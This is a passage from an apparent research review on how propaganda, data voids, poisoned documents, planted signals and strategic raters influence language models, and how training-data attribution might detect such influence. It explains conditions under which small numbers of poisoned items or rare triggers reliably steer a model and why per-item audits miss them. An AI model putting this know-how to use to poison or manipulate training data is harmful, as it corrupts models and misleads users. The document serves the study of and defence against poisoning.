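But the wording and scoring probably don't explain everything. Both audits asked the neutral question of whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Another possible reason for the lower rate in April is that NewsGuard's report had been online for more than six weeks by then. It refuted several of the claims that Alyukov and colleagues borrowed from it, so it may have helped to fill the voids before the second audit began, though neither team tested this.

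Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to Pravda to a lack of other sources. They sorted their questions into three groups and collected 32 answers to each question.

| Questions | Number | Answers that linked to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 0 of 96 |
| Claims taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 14 of 160 (9%) |
| Detailed claims found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 20 of 160 (12.5%) |

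The links turned up where chatbots had little else to cite. If grooming had worked, they argue, the links would have turned up for all kinds of questions.

This is reasonable evidence that coverage matters, but it rests on few questions, and the 96 answers without a link came from just three. The detailed questions also closely matched the Pravda stories, so a search engine might have ranked those stories highly for their wording alone. The choice of chatbot mattered at least as much as the choice of question. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with links, and Grok-2 gave the other 6.

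Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used a Pravda link to do so. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to Pravda. The claims in its answers may have come from other sources, from its training data or from a guess.

The larger problem is that grooming and data voids are compatible explanations. A flood of articles should have a large effect where no reliable pages compete with it and little effect where thousands do, so successful grooming would also produce links that appear only on obscure questions. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure stories, while Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. That is a good argument about the network's intentions, but it matters less for the outcome, because a site that copies everything will become the main source wherever nobody else has written anything, whether or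 not its operators intended that.

Other operators seem to plan to influence what chatbots say. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 leaked documents from Russia's Social Design Agency. The agency's plans included Wikipedia-like reference sites meant to influence search engines and chatbots. One project aimed at Germany called for about 200,000 pages. The agency or its partners built at least three such sites, which the hosting provider later blocked. The documents show intent, but not that any chatbot changed its answers.

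### Later audits

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each of 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. All the stories had spread on both websites and social media. The chatbots refuted the story about three-quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did.

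GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested only topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover, such as the false claim that Russia had captured a Ukrainian town. GDI, which tracks disinformation, collected 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Claude repeated the sites' claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

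The data void account predicts this contrast, but the contrast overstates the difference. GDI counted a claim as repeated even when the answer attributed it to Russia's defence ministry and warned that it was unconfirmed. Mistral presented the claim as true in 34% of all its answers (48% of those that repeated it), and Claude did so in 20% (28% of those that repeated it). The chatbots NPR tested failed or gave muddled answers about a quarter of the time. GDI also didn't test well-covered topics for comparison, so its figures show that chatbots do badly in data voids, but not how much better they would have done elsewhere.

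Google objected that questions like those in NPR's audit are rare and unlike normal use. That objection is fair for influence averaged over many questions, but not for pointwise influence, which is measured on each question separately.

### Whether the same material reaches training

None of these audits can show what the models learned in training, because chatbots that search the web may be repeating what they find. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked at training data more directly. It found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl covers about 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it, but they could still be nearly all of its pages on a topic that hardly anyone else covers.

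DFRLab could not test whether a model had absorbed the Pravda articles. Its method was to give a model the opening of an article and check whether the model continued it word for word. This requires a base model, one without chat training, and the large one DFRLab used had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed.

The model's recall of older propaganda was mixed. Common Crawl had archived an article from the Russian state outlet RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine at least 17 times, and the model reproduced it almost verbatim. But the model could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, possibly because Meta, the model's developer, filters its data. The number of pages in a public archive is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned. Continuing an article from its first sentence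 is also much easier for a model than bringing up the article's claims in answer to an ordinary question.

DFRLab says the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Some developers also remove the pages from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a training dataset that leaves out domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network.

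The evidence is stronger for state media in general. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies in *State media control influences large language models* and concluded that governments' control of the media already affects models through their training data. For example, models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

The local share can be much higher than the overall share. In an open multilingual dataset, the study found that documents closely matching Chinese state media made up about 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political figures or institutions, they made up 23%, or 14 times as much. Nobody had to plant this material for model training, and at that share it can affect a model even when other sources cover the same topic.

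### Thin topics and familiar facts

Nightshade, an attack on image generators, could use fewer than 100 images to change what a generator draws for one concept. Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that medical misinformation can affect a language model even when it makes up a very small share of the training tokens. These numbers sound alarming partly because they are compared with the whole dataset. In a set of a billion images, 100 are one in ten million. If only 900 other images show the concept, the same 100 are a tenth of the training images that show it.

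Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, come closest to varying the local share directly. They took fully pretrained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on passages about 52 well-established facts, such as the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit. Some passages gave the right answer (a puck) and others a plausible wrong one (a ball). Because the passages covered only these facts, the fraction with wrong answers was the poison's share of both the topic and the new data.

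When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. The rate was 27% to 33% when half were false, and above 55% when 90% or more were. The paper's abstract gives this last figure for all proportions from 50% up, but its results contradict that. Around 30% of the answers matched neither version. Among the rest, very roughly a tenth gave the false answer with 10% false passages, two-fifths with 50%, and four-fifths with 90% or more, so the models' answers loosely followed the proportion of false passages.

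The number of false passages predicts much less. Each training step used four passages. When every passage was false, the models visibly began to shift after about 1,000 steps, or some 4,000 false passages. A full run of about 12,000 steps with 10% poison contained roughly 4,800 false passages, yet the models retained most of the facts because the run also contained some 43,000 true passages about them.

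This is the kind of related clean data that the backdoor experiments mostly lacked, and it appears to have protected the models. The comparison is imperfect because the false passages were more spread out in the longer training run and the learning rate fell during training. It also concerns plain facts without a trigger, so it doesn't show that related data would dilute a backdoor.

Churina and colleagues found that, given the same treatment, models shifted further towards the false answer on concrete, common facts than on specialised ones, even though the common facts had appeared so often in pretraining. Coverage in the original pretraining data evidently did not protect a fact from a later update in which most of the material on the subject was false.

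The reason is unclear. The choice of wrong answers may have contributed, since "ball" is a much more common word than "puck" and may be easier for a model to switch to. The result is suggestive at best, because it is based on only 52 facts, with no count of how often each had appeared in pretraining.

The training was also unusually harsh. With continued poisoning, the models' explanations of their false answers broke down into repetitive loops, and their scores on a test of common sense fell sharply. A real update would include much unrelated text and, for a fact as familiar as the capital of France, thousands of documents that state it correctly. An attacker could not easily reach a local share of 50% on that question, though a few hundred documents might be enough to reach it on an obscure one.

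### A disease that did not exist

The extreme case is a topic with no true documents. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a skin condition called bixonimania. In early 2024, they uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, which hosts papers that have not been peer reviewed, according to Mind Matters' *AI chatbots fronted a fake eye disease and told everyone about it*, which draws on a report in *Nature*. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* confirms that chatbots then described the disease as real, although anyone who read the material could easily tell it was false.

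Two papers are far fewer than the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, so retrieval is the more likely route. A chatbot that searches for an unknown word needs only one page about it. But the experiment didn't separate retrieval from training, and a model could also have seen copies or discussions of the papers in training.

Chatbots described bixonimania in their own words, which the models in *LLM Hypnosis* rarely did with that paper's invented animal. The name helped the hoax, because only people who had come across the word would ask about it, and a search for it could lead only to the researchers' own material. A search can now also lead to accurate news reports about the hoax.

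### How well coverage predicts vulnerability

When a model retrieves sources, the amount of reliable coverage is a good predictor of which questions a few sources can decide. NPR's report cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's audit, state-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to refute a story than in those where it succeeded. The sites could have misled the model, or they could have appeared because there was little else to find.

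Wide coverage by reliable outlets doesn't keep propaganda out altogether. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. The topics included peace talks and attitudes to NATO, which thousands of reliable outlets cover. Nearly one answer in five referred to Russian state-controlled media, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. An answer can refer to a state outlet without adopting its claims, and such an outlet may be the right source for the Kremlin's own position.

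Chatbots differ in how they handle poor sources. In GDI's audit, Claude and Mistral repeated claims equally often, but Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated and Mistral only 20%. The amount of coverage online can't explain that difference, because both had the same web to search.

Blocking known propaganda sites seems to be of limited help. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to 1. The number that agreed with the false claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and turned to the network's social media posts instead, although Alyukov and colleagues still found it linking to the sites in late April. An exclusion list doesn't supply reliable sources to replace the ones it removes.

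In training, coverage is a weaker guide to what a model says, because a document's effect also depends on when it arrives, how often it repeats a claim and what the developer filters out. Reliable documents help, and Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

Corrections may not undo everything, though. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents and then on truthful corrections. The models went back to stating the fact correctly, but their decisions that depended on it did not recover. In a second test, with misleading Facebook posts about arson in the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, some models stopped repeating the posts' inflated number of arrests but still asserted that police had arrested people for arson. A chatbot that relies on a search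 engine can change its whole answer the same day the engine finds a better page, whereas a model that learned the falsehood in training may answer a direct question correctly and still act on the falsehood.

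## Whether poisoning results apply to people who exaggerate their preferences

Attackers and propagandists want a model to misbehave or mislead. Principals, the people a shared model is supposed to serve, have a milder motive for supplying misleading data: they may exaggerate their preferences to make the model suit them better. If a few hundred items can decide a model's answer, exaggerating might benefit them. That would undermine approximate incentive compatibility, which depends on each person having only a small effect.

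### How a principal differs from an attacker

| | Backdoor attacker | Principal who exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | A chosen behaviour when the trigger appears | Answers closer to their own preferences on questions they care about |
| Knows | The trigger, which nobody else knows | Their own preferences and, roughly, other people's |
| Controls | Usually the input as well as the answer or label | Often only the label, on comparisons the developer assigned |
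| Other people's data on the same question | Practically none | Anything from none to a great deal |

One reason to apply the poisoning results to principals is that training uses only the data, so a saboteur and a sincere enthusiast who submit identical labels give the developer the same model. A principal can also be almost the only person rating a question without inventing a trigger. For example, someone who breeds a rare kind of sheep may care mostly about questions that hardly anyone else rates. If they rate their own conversations with a chatbot, they also choose the prompts, as the attacker did in *LLM Hypnosis*.

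Poisoning results may overstate the influence of people who exaggerate their preferences. People mostly disagree about matters that many of them care about, such as how readily a model should refuse a risky request, and honest ratings on those questions counteract an exaggerated one. Most contested questions plausibly have many raters, but this is an assumption about how developers collect data and has not been measured. A principal also wants to change the model's answers to ordinary questions, so a trigger is of no use to them. Pathmanathan and colleagues found attacks on preference data far harder without one.

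### What a lie is worth

Which case applies depends on what the principal cares about. Let $w(x)$ be the fraction of their concern that falls on question $x$, so that the weights add up to 1. Let $D(x)$ be the difference between the model's answer when they lie and its answer when they report honestly. If their satisfaction changes by at most $B$ for each unit an answer moves, their gain from lying, $G$, satisfies

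$$G\le B\sum_x w(x)\,D(x).$$

Pointwise influence differs slightly from $D(x)$ because it compares the model with one trained without the person's data. But $D(x)$ can't exceed the pointwise influence of the honest data plus that of the lie, so a limit on pointwise influence also limits $D(x)$.

Averaged influence weights each question by $p(x)$, its fraction of typical queries. Suppose the principal's concern with any question is at most $R$ times its fraction of queries, so $w(x)\le R\,p(x)$. Then

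$$G\le B\,R\sum_x p(x)\,D(x).$$

If their concerns match everyone's queries exactly, $R$ is 1. With $B=1$ and an average change of 0.000025, they gain at most 0.000025. If $R$ is 10, the limit is still only 0.00025. But suppose the sheep breeder puts a tenth of their concern on one question that makes up one query in 10 million. $R$ is then at least a million and the limit is at least 25, which rules nothing out on a scale from 0 to 1. The breeder's gain depends mainly on $D(x)$ for that question. If lying moves the answer by 0.5 in the direction they want, they gain about 0.05.

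A large $D(x)$ requires a large weight in the answer, but a principal with too much weight has little reason to lie. Suppose a model would recommend something with strength 0.3 without the principal's ratings, and the principal's ideal is 0.6. If their ratings have weight $s$, honesty produces an answer of $0.3+0.3s$, which falls short of their ideal by $0.3(1-s)$. Reporting 1 instead of 0.6 can add at most $0.4s$. The most they can gain by lying is the smaller of these two amounts:

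$$\min\{0.3(1-s),\ 0.4s\}.$$

The table compares this with the effect of an attacker who wants an answer of 1 and has the same weight.

| Weight in the answer | Attacker's effect | Principal's gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025% | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 43% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0 |

An attacker's effect keeps growing with weight, but a principal's gain from exaggerating peaks at a weight of about 43% and then falls, because someone whose ratings nearly settle a question can get what they want by rating honestly. The temptation to exaggerate is strongest where a few raters disagree, or where a single rater wants to shift a model that already leans the other way. A large gain on a question therefore requires high pointwise influence, but high influence doesn't guarantee a large gain.

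### When a planted signal is sure to work

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied people who fall between attackers and ordinary principals. Their example is a group of workers who alter their own data so that a platform's model treats them better. Each person supplies one item, and the group makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the population. Members add a signal to their items, much like a trigger, and give those items a target label. The group's success, $S(\alpha)$, is the probability that the trained model gives the target label to an ordinary item after someone adds the signal to it. The theorem is

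$$S(\alpha)\ge 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-\epsilon)\Delta+\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\cdot\xi.$$

Here $\xi$ is an upper limit on the fraction of ordinary items that already contain the signal. $\Delta$, which earlier meant pointwise influence, is now the largest gap, over all inputs with the signal, between how often ordinary items have their most common label and how often they have the target label. $\epsilon$ measures how far the model falls short of the best possible classifier, and is 0 when the model matches it.

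Take a perfect classifier and the least favourable gap, $\Delta=1$. The middle fraction is then 1, which gives the simpler form in *Performative Prediction* (2023). For a group with a share of 0.1%, $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ is 999, so

$$S\ge 1-999\,\xi.$$

If one ordinary item in a million contains the signal, the group succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. If 1% of ordinary items contain it, the right-hand side is about $-9$, which guarantees nothing, although the group might still succeed. The guarantee disappears once the signal is about as common in ordinary data as the group is in the population. A less accurate classifier weakens the guarantee only moderately. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the 999 becomes about 1,249.

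In a population of 10 million items, the group supplies 10,000, all with the signal. A one-in-a-million signal appears in about 10 ordinary items, while a signal found in 1% of ordinary items appears in about 100,000. If the group supplies $k$ items and $n$ ordinary items contain the signal, the simpler bound is $1-n/k$. The size of the population cancels out, so the bound depends on local share, although the theorem is stated in terms of the group's share of all items.

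If no ordinary item contains the signal, the theorem guarantees that a group of any size will succeed, because it assumes that the company learns from the exact distribution of the data. Real training is less efficient, which is why 100 poisoned documents could be too few in the pretraining experiments.

The other quantity, $\Delta$, weakens the argument that having many raters protects a contested question. Suppose 1% of ordinary items concern a topic, and the labels on every input about it split 51 to 49 against the group. $\Delta$ is then 0.02, and the guarantee for a group with a share of 0.1% rises from nothing to 80%. In the population of 10 million, the group's 10,000 items easily outweigh a margin of about 2,000 among 100,000. This assumes that the group puts all its items on that topic and that the model gives whichever answer is most common. A model that reproduced the 51 to 49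 split would move much less.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, using a small language model that predicts each person's skills. When group members could change both the text and the skill labels, they reliably controlled the prediction with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When they could change only the text, they had to alter about a tenth of the résumés that already had the target skill, or 1% to 5% of the dataset. Even then, they could add the skill to the model's list but could not reliably make it the top prediction. The results come from more than 2,000 training runs, but the dataset size was fixed, so they don't separate the effect of the number of altered résumés from the effect of their share of the data.

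### Raters who cannot choose the question

An annotator typically controls only the label, whereas group members in the harder résumé test controlled only the text. If the developer assigns comparisons at random and an annotator labels 0.1% of them, the annotator can expect to supply only 0.1% of the labels on any topic, however rare. The planted signal worked because group members put it in all their items and hardly anyone else used it. An annotator with random assignments cannot concentrate their labels on one topic in that way.

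The local-share formula makes this precise. If $m$ labels bear on a question and the principal supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of all labels, they expect to supply $\alpha m$ of these. Their expected weight in the answer is

$$\frac{\alpha m}{m+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is again the weight of the model's prior. This is less than $\alpha$ for every question. Random assignment therefore restores the proportional influence bound question by question, even for people who care about only one obscure topic.

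Random assignment limits what raters can gain by exaggerating only on average, before anyone knows who will rate what. A sheep breeder might receive one of only three comparisons about the breed, and would recognise the opportunity before answering. Random assignment makes such opportunities rare but no less valuable, so some raters may still have much to gain when they answer.

Many raters aren't assigned questions at random. A developer may send medical questions to doctors, and users who rate a chatbot's answers have usually chosen the subject. The annotators in the dataset that Rando and Tramèr poisoned had also chosen their subjects. The poisoning results are more relevant to these raters because they can supply a far larger share of the ratings on one subject than of all ratings.

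Groups can gain more than individuals, but each member has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose joining costs $c$, and someone who stays out still receives a fraction $\gamma$ of the benefit. Hardt and colleagues show that joining is worthwhile only if

$$S(\alpha)>\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $c=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the group must already succeed more than half the time. A shared model gives everyone the same answers, so $\gamma$ is close to 1, and at 0.99 the condition can't be met. However, exaggerating a rating takes almost no effort. People who want the same change may exaggerate in the same direction without organising, and the limit on each person's gain doesn't limit their combined effect. Opponents can exaggerate too, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that a group's guarantee shrinks when other groups plant competing signals.

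### What theory predicts about strategic raters

Kleine Buening and colleagues give each labeler a fixed set of comparisons, so a labeler can lie only about which answer they prefer. A labeler who lies answers every comparison as if they held the same false preferences. The reward is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and labelers care how the final model behaves.

In their worst case, a labeler gains by lying about a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose the answers one labeler wants happen to be unusually long, and everyone is indifferent to length. By pretending to love long answers, the labeler can move the model towards the answers they want. This weakens the local-share argument, because even if thousands of people have rated the question the liar cares about, the lie works through a feature on which nobody else has expressed a preference.

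When preference comparisons are pooled, people can also help their favorite answer win by lying about how they rank the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes how ordinary preference training can implicitly rank answers by a Borda count, in which an answer scores a point for each alternative that a voter ranks below it. Suppose three people rank the answers B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. B wins by 8 points to 7. If the two A supporters still rank A first but falsely rank B last, B drops to 6 points and A wins with 7.

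Kleine Buening and colleagues treat training as an election and prove that complete protection against lying can serve labelers badly as a group, because a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. They therefore propose a method that leaves a small incentive to lie. It estimates each labeler's preferences separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable estimates within the margin of error.

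Medians discourage exaggeration. If five people's true weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.36 and the median 0.3. When the last person reports 1 instead, the mean rises to 0.44 and the median stays at 0.3. In the full method, estimation errors leave some room for manipulation, and the gain from lying is at most about

$$\kappa\sqrt{d/r},$$

ignoring constants and a logarithmic term. Here $d$ is the number of features, $r$ is the number of comparisons each labeler answers, and $\kappa$ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. A hundred times as many comparisons per person cuts the limit to a tenth. The labeler's share of the data hardly enters, so protection comes from knowing each person's preferences accurately instead of from drowning them out.

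The method assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently, which real answers rarely allow. It may also need a huge amount of data. One term in the upper bound on lost welfare grows like $m\sqrt{d/r}$ for $m$ labelers, $d$ features and $r$ comparisons per labeler. With 100 labelers and 10 features, and ignoring constants and coverage, that term falls to 1 only when each labeler answers 100,000 comparisons. The actual loss could be much smaller than the upper bound.

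Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary pooled training. They assume that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use, and that people's preferences are linear in a fixed set of features. They prove that the trained model has the same overall effect on welfare as answering each question by picking one of its labelers at random and following that person's choice. A labeler's weight on a question is therefore their share of the labeling for that question.

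In this model, exaggeration helps only because honest choices are noisy. Someone who likes one answer slightly more, by 0.4 on the reward scale, would honestly choose it about 60% of the time. A liar can choose it every time, which adds 40 percentage points times their local share. If people always choose the answer they prefer, they have nothing to exaggerate, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training becomes strategyproof.

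The two analyses differ mainly in what the trained model does with the ratings. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that divides its answers roughly as the labelers divided theirs, so a small lie has a small effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues study one that picks the policy with the best estimated reward, and a slight exaggeration can change which policy that is. RLHF lies between these, because it maximises reward but penalises departures from the starting model. A drawback of strategyproofness is that a random labeler's vote doesn't show how strongly they feel, so the weak preferences of a large majority can override something that matters enormously to a few people. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses of this kind in four datasets of real human choices, but they didn't measure whether anyone had lied.

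### What people do when they know they are training a model

No published experiment appears to have let people exaggerate their preferences, trained a shared model on their ratings, and measured how much closer the model's answers came to what those people wanted. Existing studies with human participants cover only parts of this.

People exaggerate their preferences when averaging makes the advantage obvious. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Mean versus median voting in multi-dimensional budget allocation problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), participants decided how to divide a fixed budget among public projects. When the outcome was the mean of their proposals, they made extreme proposals in situations where the best strategy was easy to identify. Few raters could work out the best strategy for RLHF, so raters may exaggerate less, or in ways that don't help them.

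*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) found strong evidence, from a laboratory experiment and a survey, that users adapt their behaviour to shape their future recommendations. But those users were influencing what they themselves would see, so they had a much larger stake and a much larger effect than one rater of a shared model.

The closest evidence on training comes from *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which used the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with $1 to $6 at stake. Participants who knew their choices would train an AI changed their behaviour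 to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training. The change persisted in a later session, even though the researchers told them their choices would no longer train anything.

The same researchers then tested whether people would train an AI out of selfish calculation. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), some participants trained an AI that would respond to their own later proposals. Accepting unfair offers would have earned them more money at the time and taught the AI to accept unfair offers from them. Participants rejected unfair offers instead.

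These experiments suggest that people who distort training data often do so on principle. That is a problem for approximate incentive compatibility, which assumes that people won't bother to distort data for a tiny personal gain. Someone who would change their choices to make the model fair, even with no personal benefit, has no reason to stop because the benefit is small. But the stakes in these games were a few dollars, and a rater with a business to promote might behave more selfishly.

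Two studies found that preference data can be misleading even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, and reward models trained on the unstable labels looked normal on standard measures. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

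Errors of this size would make modest exaggeration hard to detect. The reversals also bear on the assumption that contested questions have plenty of raters. A majority that changes when some annotators are removed was probably narrow or based on few people, unless the filter removed a large fraction of the annotators. On such prompts, one determined rater could have a substantial effect.

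## Measuring what each contributor changed with training-data attribution

A developer could find out how much a few raters or web pages affected an answer by training the model again without their data and comparing the two models. Training-data attribution methods estimate the result of that comparison without retraining. If the estimates are accurate, an audit could measure a contributor's influence instead of relying on the proportional influence bound, which assumes that the influence is small because the contributor's share of the data is small.

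### Estimating the effect of removing one item

Suppose an auditor wants to know how far training item $i$ raised $f$, the log-probability that the model gives a certain answer to a certain question. The exact measure is leave-one-out influence,

$$I_i=f(\hat\theta)-f(\hat\theta_{-i}),$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters after training on all $N$ items and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters after training on all of them except $i$. Computing it for every item would take $N$ extra training runs.

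Influence functions replace the retraining with a small calculation. In the derivation that Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, set out, the first step is to add a tiny extra weight $\epsilon$ to the item's loss $\ell_i$. The parameters then minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \ell_j(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

At a minimum, the gradient is zero. Close to $\hat\theta$, the gradient of the average loss is about $H(\theta-\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the curvature matrix. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the item's loss, then

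$$H(\theta-\hat\theta)+\epsilon g_i\approx 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta-\hat\theta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}g_i.$$

Halder and colleagues used the same formula for a poisoned share of the data. Each item starts with weight $1/N$, so removing one means setting $\epsilon=-1/N$. The last step is to work out how much that shift in the parameters changes $f$. Since $f$ is minus the loss on the tested answer, whose gradient is $g_x$, the result is

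$$I_i\approx\frac{1}{N}\,g_x^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

The estimate is the test gradient times the inverse curvature times the training gradient. It is large when the two gradients point the same way, especially in a direction with low curvature, which the other data hardly constrains. If the gradients are 2 and 3 along a direction with curvature 0.01, one item among 10 million adds 0.00006 to the log-probability of the tested answer. With curvature 0.00001, it adds 0.06, although its share of the training data is the same.

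To score a contributor on one question, the auditor adds up the estimates for all of that contributor's items. Ten items that each add 0.06 would give a score of 0.6, meaning they multiplied the answer's probability by about 1.8.

### How well the estimates match retraining

The curvature matrix of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate it. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023, does so layer by layer. TRAK, also from 2023, compresses the gradients with random projections and averages over several checkpoints. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead works backwards through every update of the training run to calculate exactly how a small change in each item's weight would have changed the answer.

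Researchers usually check such methods by removing a random subset of the data, often 1%, and retraining. They predict the effect of the removal by summing the scores of the removed items. After doing this for many subsets, they calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for random guesses. Because training is partly random, *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) repeats the retraining several times for each subset and averages the results. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so only the removed items differ.

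Two studies tested MAGIC further. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation it needs with a method called SPELL, which handles combinations of questions in one backward pass. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to small language models that they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic.

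| Method | Model and the training covered | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Best of TRAK and EK-FAC | ResNet-9 image classifier, all training | 0.25 |
| MAGIC | ResNet-9 image classifier, all training | 0.96 |
| TRAK and EK-FAC | Gemma-2B language model, fine-tuning | No better than chance |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B language model, fine-tuning | 0.97 |
| MAGIC, 500 passes for 500 questions | 92M language model, fine-tuning | 0.995 |
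| SPELL, 100 passes for 500 questions | 92M language model, fine-tuning | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 86M language model, all training | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| MAGIC | 152M language model, 100 training steps | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The near-perfect results for language models all come from fine-tuning or short stretches of training. Over the full run of about 30,500 steps, the numbers in Lee and colleagues' calculation grew until 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting that growth produced finite scores, but they were little better than guesses. In the 86-million-parameter model, the method had already failed in a window of 400 steps, although the batch size also differed. An auditor can trust MAGIC for a short, tested stretch of training, but not yet for a whole pretraining run.

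Compute is another limit. One MAGIC pass takes as much compute as three to five training runs and covers a single question, so an audit of 500 questions would take the equivalent of 1,500 to 2,500 runs. For one question about the image classifier, TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC, but the compute they need hardly rises with more questions. Retraining without one contributor takes a single run and gives that contributor's influence on every question, so MAGIC takes less compute only when there are several times as many contributors as questions.

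The scores for individual items are also specific to one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new rankings of the same blocks of text correlated with the original rankings at 0.09 or less. Patterns across whole document types did recur. If a contributor's items resemble one another the way documents of the same type do, auditing contributors may be more repeatable than auditing individual items.

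### Why adding up the items can miss a contributor

Random subsets are a kind test, because they rarely contain many items that do the same job. A poisoner's items usually do. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama fine-tuning runs shows what can go wrong. For a dataset of 10,000 items, it gives these effects on the attack success rate, in percentage points:

| Poisoned items | Success rate | Effect of removing one | Sum of those effects | Effect of removing all |
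|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 33% | 4.8 | 71 | 33 |
| 30 | 78% | 1.3 | 38 | 78 |
| 60 | 86% | 0.015 | 0.9 | 86 |

With 60 poisoned items, removing one makes almost no difference, because the other 59 are more than enough for the attack to succeed. The 60 individual effects add up to less than 1 point, while removing all the items together lowers the success rate by about 86 points. With 15 items, each is still needed, so the sum overstates the effect of removing them all. The more thoroughly an attack has succeeded, the more harmless its items look when tested one at a time. An auditor who retrained without one of the 60 items could not detect the effect in a test of 300 prompts, where one changed answer moves the rate by 0.33 points.

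Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that summed influence estimates often ranked groups of training examples well even when the estimates' magnitudes were badly wrong. They also showed that this accuracy in ranking depends on properties of the data and need not hold in general.

One fix is to account for overlap between pairs of items. The estimator of Heo and colleagues adds a term that grows when two items shift the model in similar ways, and it tracked the results of retraining better than plain sums did for six combinations of dataset and small model. In the Llama example, this correction is too small. Removing two of the 60 items lowers the success rate by slightly more than twice the effect of removing one. Adding that excess for all 1,770 pairs raises the estimate for removing all 60 from 0.9 points to about 5,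 far short of 86.

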